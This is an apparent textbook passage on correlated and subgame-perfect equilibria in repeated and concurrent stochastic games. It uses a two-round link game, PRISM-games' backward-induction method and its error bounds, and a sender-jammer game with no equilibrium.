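Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute in one-shot games. The conditions are linear in the probabilities σ(m), so linear programming can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest total is NP-hard. The advantage is less clear in games with several rounds, because a mediator who hands out complete plans at the start must choose among exponentially many. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) takes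 up the complexity of computing correlated equilibria in such games, which it describes as a major open problem that Papadimitriou and Roughgarden first highlighted in 2008.

A real system also needs something to draw the recommendations. *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* (2025) proposes drawing them with programs on a blockchain, so that the players need not trust a mediator.

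### Recommendations that remain credible

A correlated equilibrium can rely on non-credible threats, just as a Nash equilibrium can. For example, the jamming profile of the channel game is a correlated equilibrium in which the mediator always makes the same recommendations, including to jam after a collision. In a subgame-perfect correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by disobeying the mediator after any history. If the mediator draws new recommendations in each round, we can test one round at a time by replacing uᵢ(m) in the condition above with the expected payoff when the players choose m now and obey from then on.

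Suppose the processes play the link game twice, with a new message each time, and each tries to maximise the expected number of its own messages that arrive. The mediator wants both to use the slow link in the first round, but either could gain 0.125 by switching to the fast one, so play in the second round has to deter them from switching.

The mediator could threaten to recommend the fast link to both processes in the second round if either uses it in the first. A process that deviated would get 0.75 in the first round and at most 0.25 in the second, so at most 1 in total, compared with 0.625 + 0.5625 = 1.1875 for obeying. Obeying is therefore a correlated equilibrium, but the threat is not credible, because after a deviation each process would rather switch to the slow link than obey.

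The mediator can make the threat credible by using the correlated equilibrium with payoffs (0.4, 0.4) as the punishment. A deviation then yields 0.75 + 0.4 = 1.15, which is still less than 1.1875, and neither process gains by disobeying in the second round. The mediator does not need to know which process deviated.

This would not work without private signals if the state showed only that someone had used the fast link. Each process would have to get at least 0.125 less in the second round after a deviation than after obedience, so their total would have to fall by at least 0.25. But every Nash equilibrium of the link game has the same total, 1. A shared signal can therefore sometimes solve the problem of hidden deviators from the section on simultaneous moves, even without a third player to carry out the punishment.

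*Verification of Correlated Equilibria in Concurrent Reachability Games*, a paper from April 2026, shows that checking a correlated equilibrium is P-complete, while checking a subgame-perfect one needs only log-squared space. The reason is the same as for Nash equilibria and SPEs. Without subgame perfection, the algorithm has to solve a Markov decision process to find the best way of disobeying from the start, whereas for a subgame-perfect equilibrium it only has to compute the probabilities under obedience and compare single changes.

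The gap closes when the input gives the recommendations as a Bayesian network, which lists the direct dependencies between random quantities and a small probability table for each one. If each of 20 players has two actions and each recommendation depends directly only on the previous player's, the network needs 39 numbers, whereas a full table would need over a million. The gap probably closes because calculating a probability from a Bayesian network is already hard in general, so this step dominates both checks.

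### What PRISM-games computes

PRISM-games, a model checker for games with chance, looks for equilibria instead of checking given ones. Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and Santos developed its methods for concurrent games in a series of papers, including *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020). The user writes a temporal formula that gives each coalition of players an objective, such as the probability of reaching a target or an expected reward. For a game with a deadline, the program works backwards:

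1. At each state, it builds a one-shot game from the current transition probabilities and the values already computed for the next states.
2. It finds an equilibrium of this one-shot game, choosing one that is best by the user's criterion.
3. It records each player's payoff as the new value of the state, then moves one step earlier.

Each choice is an equilibrium given what follows, so the result is an SPE. The usual criterion is social welfare, which here means the sum of the players' payoffs, whereas in Bhaduri's work it means the number of winners. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) extended the method from two coalitions to any number.

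*Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) added correlated equilibria and a second criterion, social fairness, which minimises the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. The paper's case studies suggest that correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, give players more equal payoffs, and can raise the total. In the link game, the two pure equilibria have a payoff difference of 0.5, while the best correlated equilibrium has a difference of 0 and a higher total.

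However, choosing the best equilibrium at each state does not always give the best SPE of the whole game. In the two-round link game, this method picks the payoffs (0.5625, 0.5625) in the second round after every history. Nothing then deters a process from using the fast link in the first round, so each process gets 1.125 in total. The credible punishment above gives each 1.1875, but it requires the mediator to choose a bad equilibrium after a deviation. A user who takes the program's answer as the greatest welfare rational players can achieve may therefore underestimate that welfare.

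Without a deadline, PRISM-games repeats the backward step until the values change very little, so its equilibria are approximate. The size of the error depends on how soon the game is likely to end. Suppose that at every move the game ends with probability at least 0.1, so the expected number of remaining moves is at most 10. If one more step changes no value by more than 0.001, the last computed choices give an ε-SPE with ε = 0.02, because complying gives at least the computed value minus 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, and deviating gives at most the computed value plus 0.01. If the game might never end, there is no such bound, and a player may gain a lot by deviating forever even when one more step barely changes the values.

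The results also depend on accurate transition probabilities, which designers often have to estimate. In the link game, suppose the chance of delivery when both use the slow link is between 0.5 and 0.75, instead of exactly 0.625. The probability of using the slow link in the randomised equilibrium is then 1/2 at one end of the range and 1 at the other. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games to find worst-case guarantees for models with uncertain probabilities.

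### Games that may never end

A stopping game has no deadline but ends with probability 1 whatever the players do. With finitely many states and actions, it always has a randomised SPE in which each player's choice depends only on the current state. The proof is like the one for discounted rewards, because the game is unlikely to continue into the distant future. Henzinger and Thejaswini's 2026 paper develops algorithms for concurrent stopping games.

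Even a simple game can have no equilibrium if it may continue forever. Suppose process 1 has one message to send and a jammer can fire once. In each round, process 1 either sends or waits, and the jammer either fires or holds.

| Process 1 | Jammer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| send | hold | the message arrives |
| send | fire | the message is lost |
| wait | fire | the jammer is spent, so the message arrives |
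| wait | hold | another round |

Process 1 can send with probability 0.01 in each round. If the jammer fires, it destroys the message with probability at most 0.01. If it never fires, the message arrives eventually. Process 1 can therefore secure a payoff of at least 0.99, and by lowering the sending probability it can secure any payoff below 1.

Suppose the jammer wins whenever the message does not arrive. In an equilibrium, process 1 would have to get a payoff of 1 and the jammer a payoff of 0. If process 1 ever sends with positive probability, the jammer can gain by firing in the first round where this happens. If process 1 never sends, the jammer can win by holding forever. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, even a randomised one.

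In this version the jammer has a safety objective. If it instead wins only by destroying the message, both players have reachability objectives, and the game does have an SPE, in which process 1 always waits and the jammer always fires. The message arrives, and the jammer cannot do better because process 1 never sends.

Nobody knows whether Nash equilibria or SPEs always exist when every player has a reachability objective. A 2004 paper claimed a two-player counterexample, but Rajasekaran and Vardi report that Bouyer, Markey and Stan found a flaw in it in 2014.
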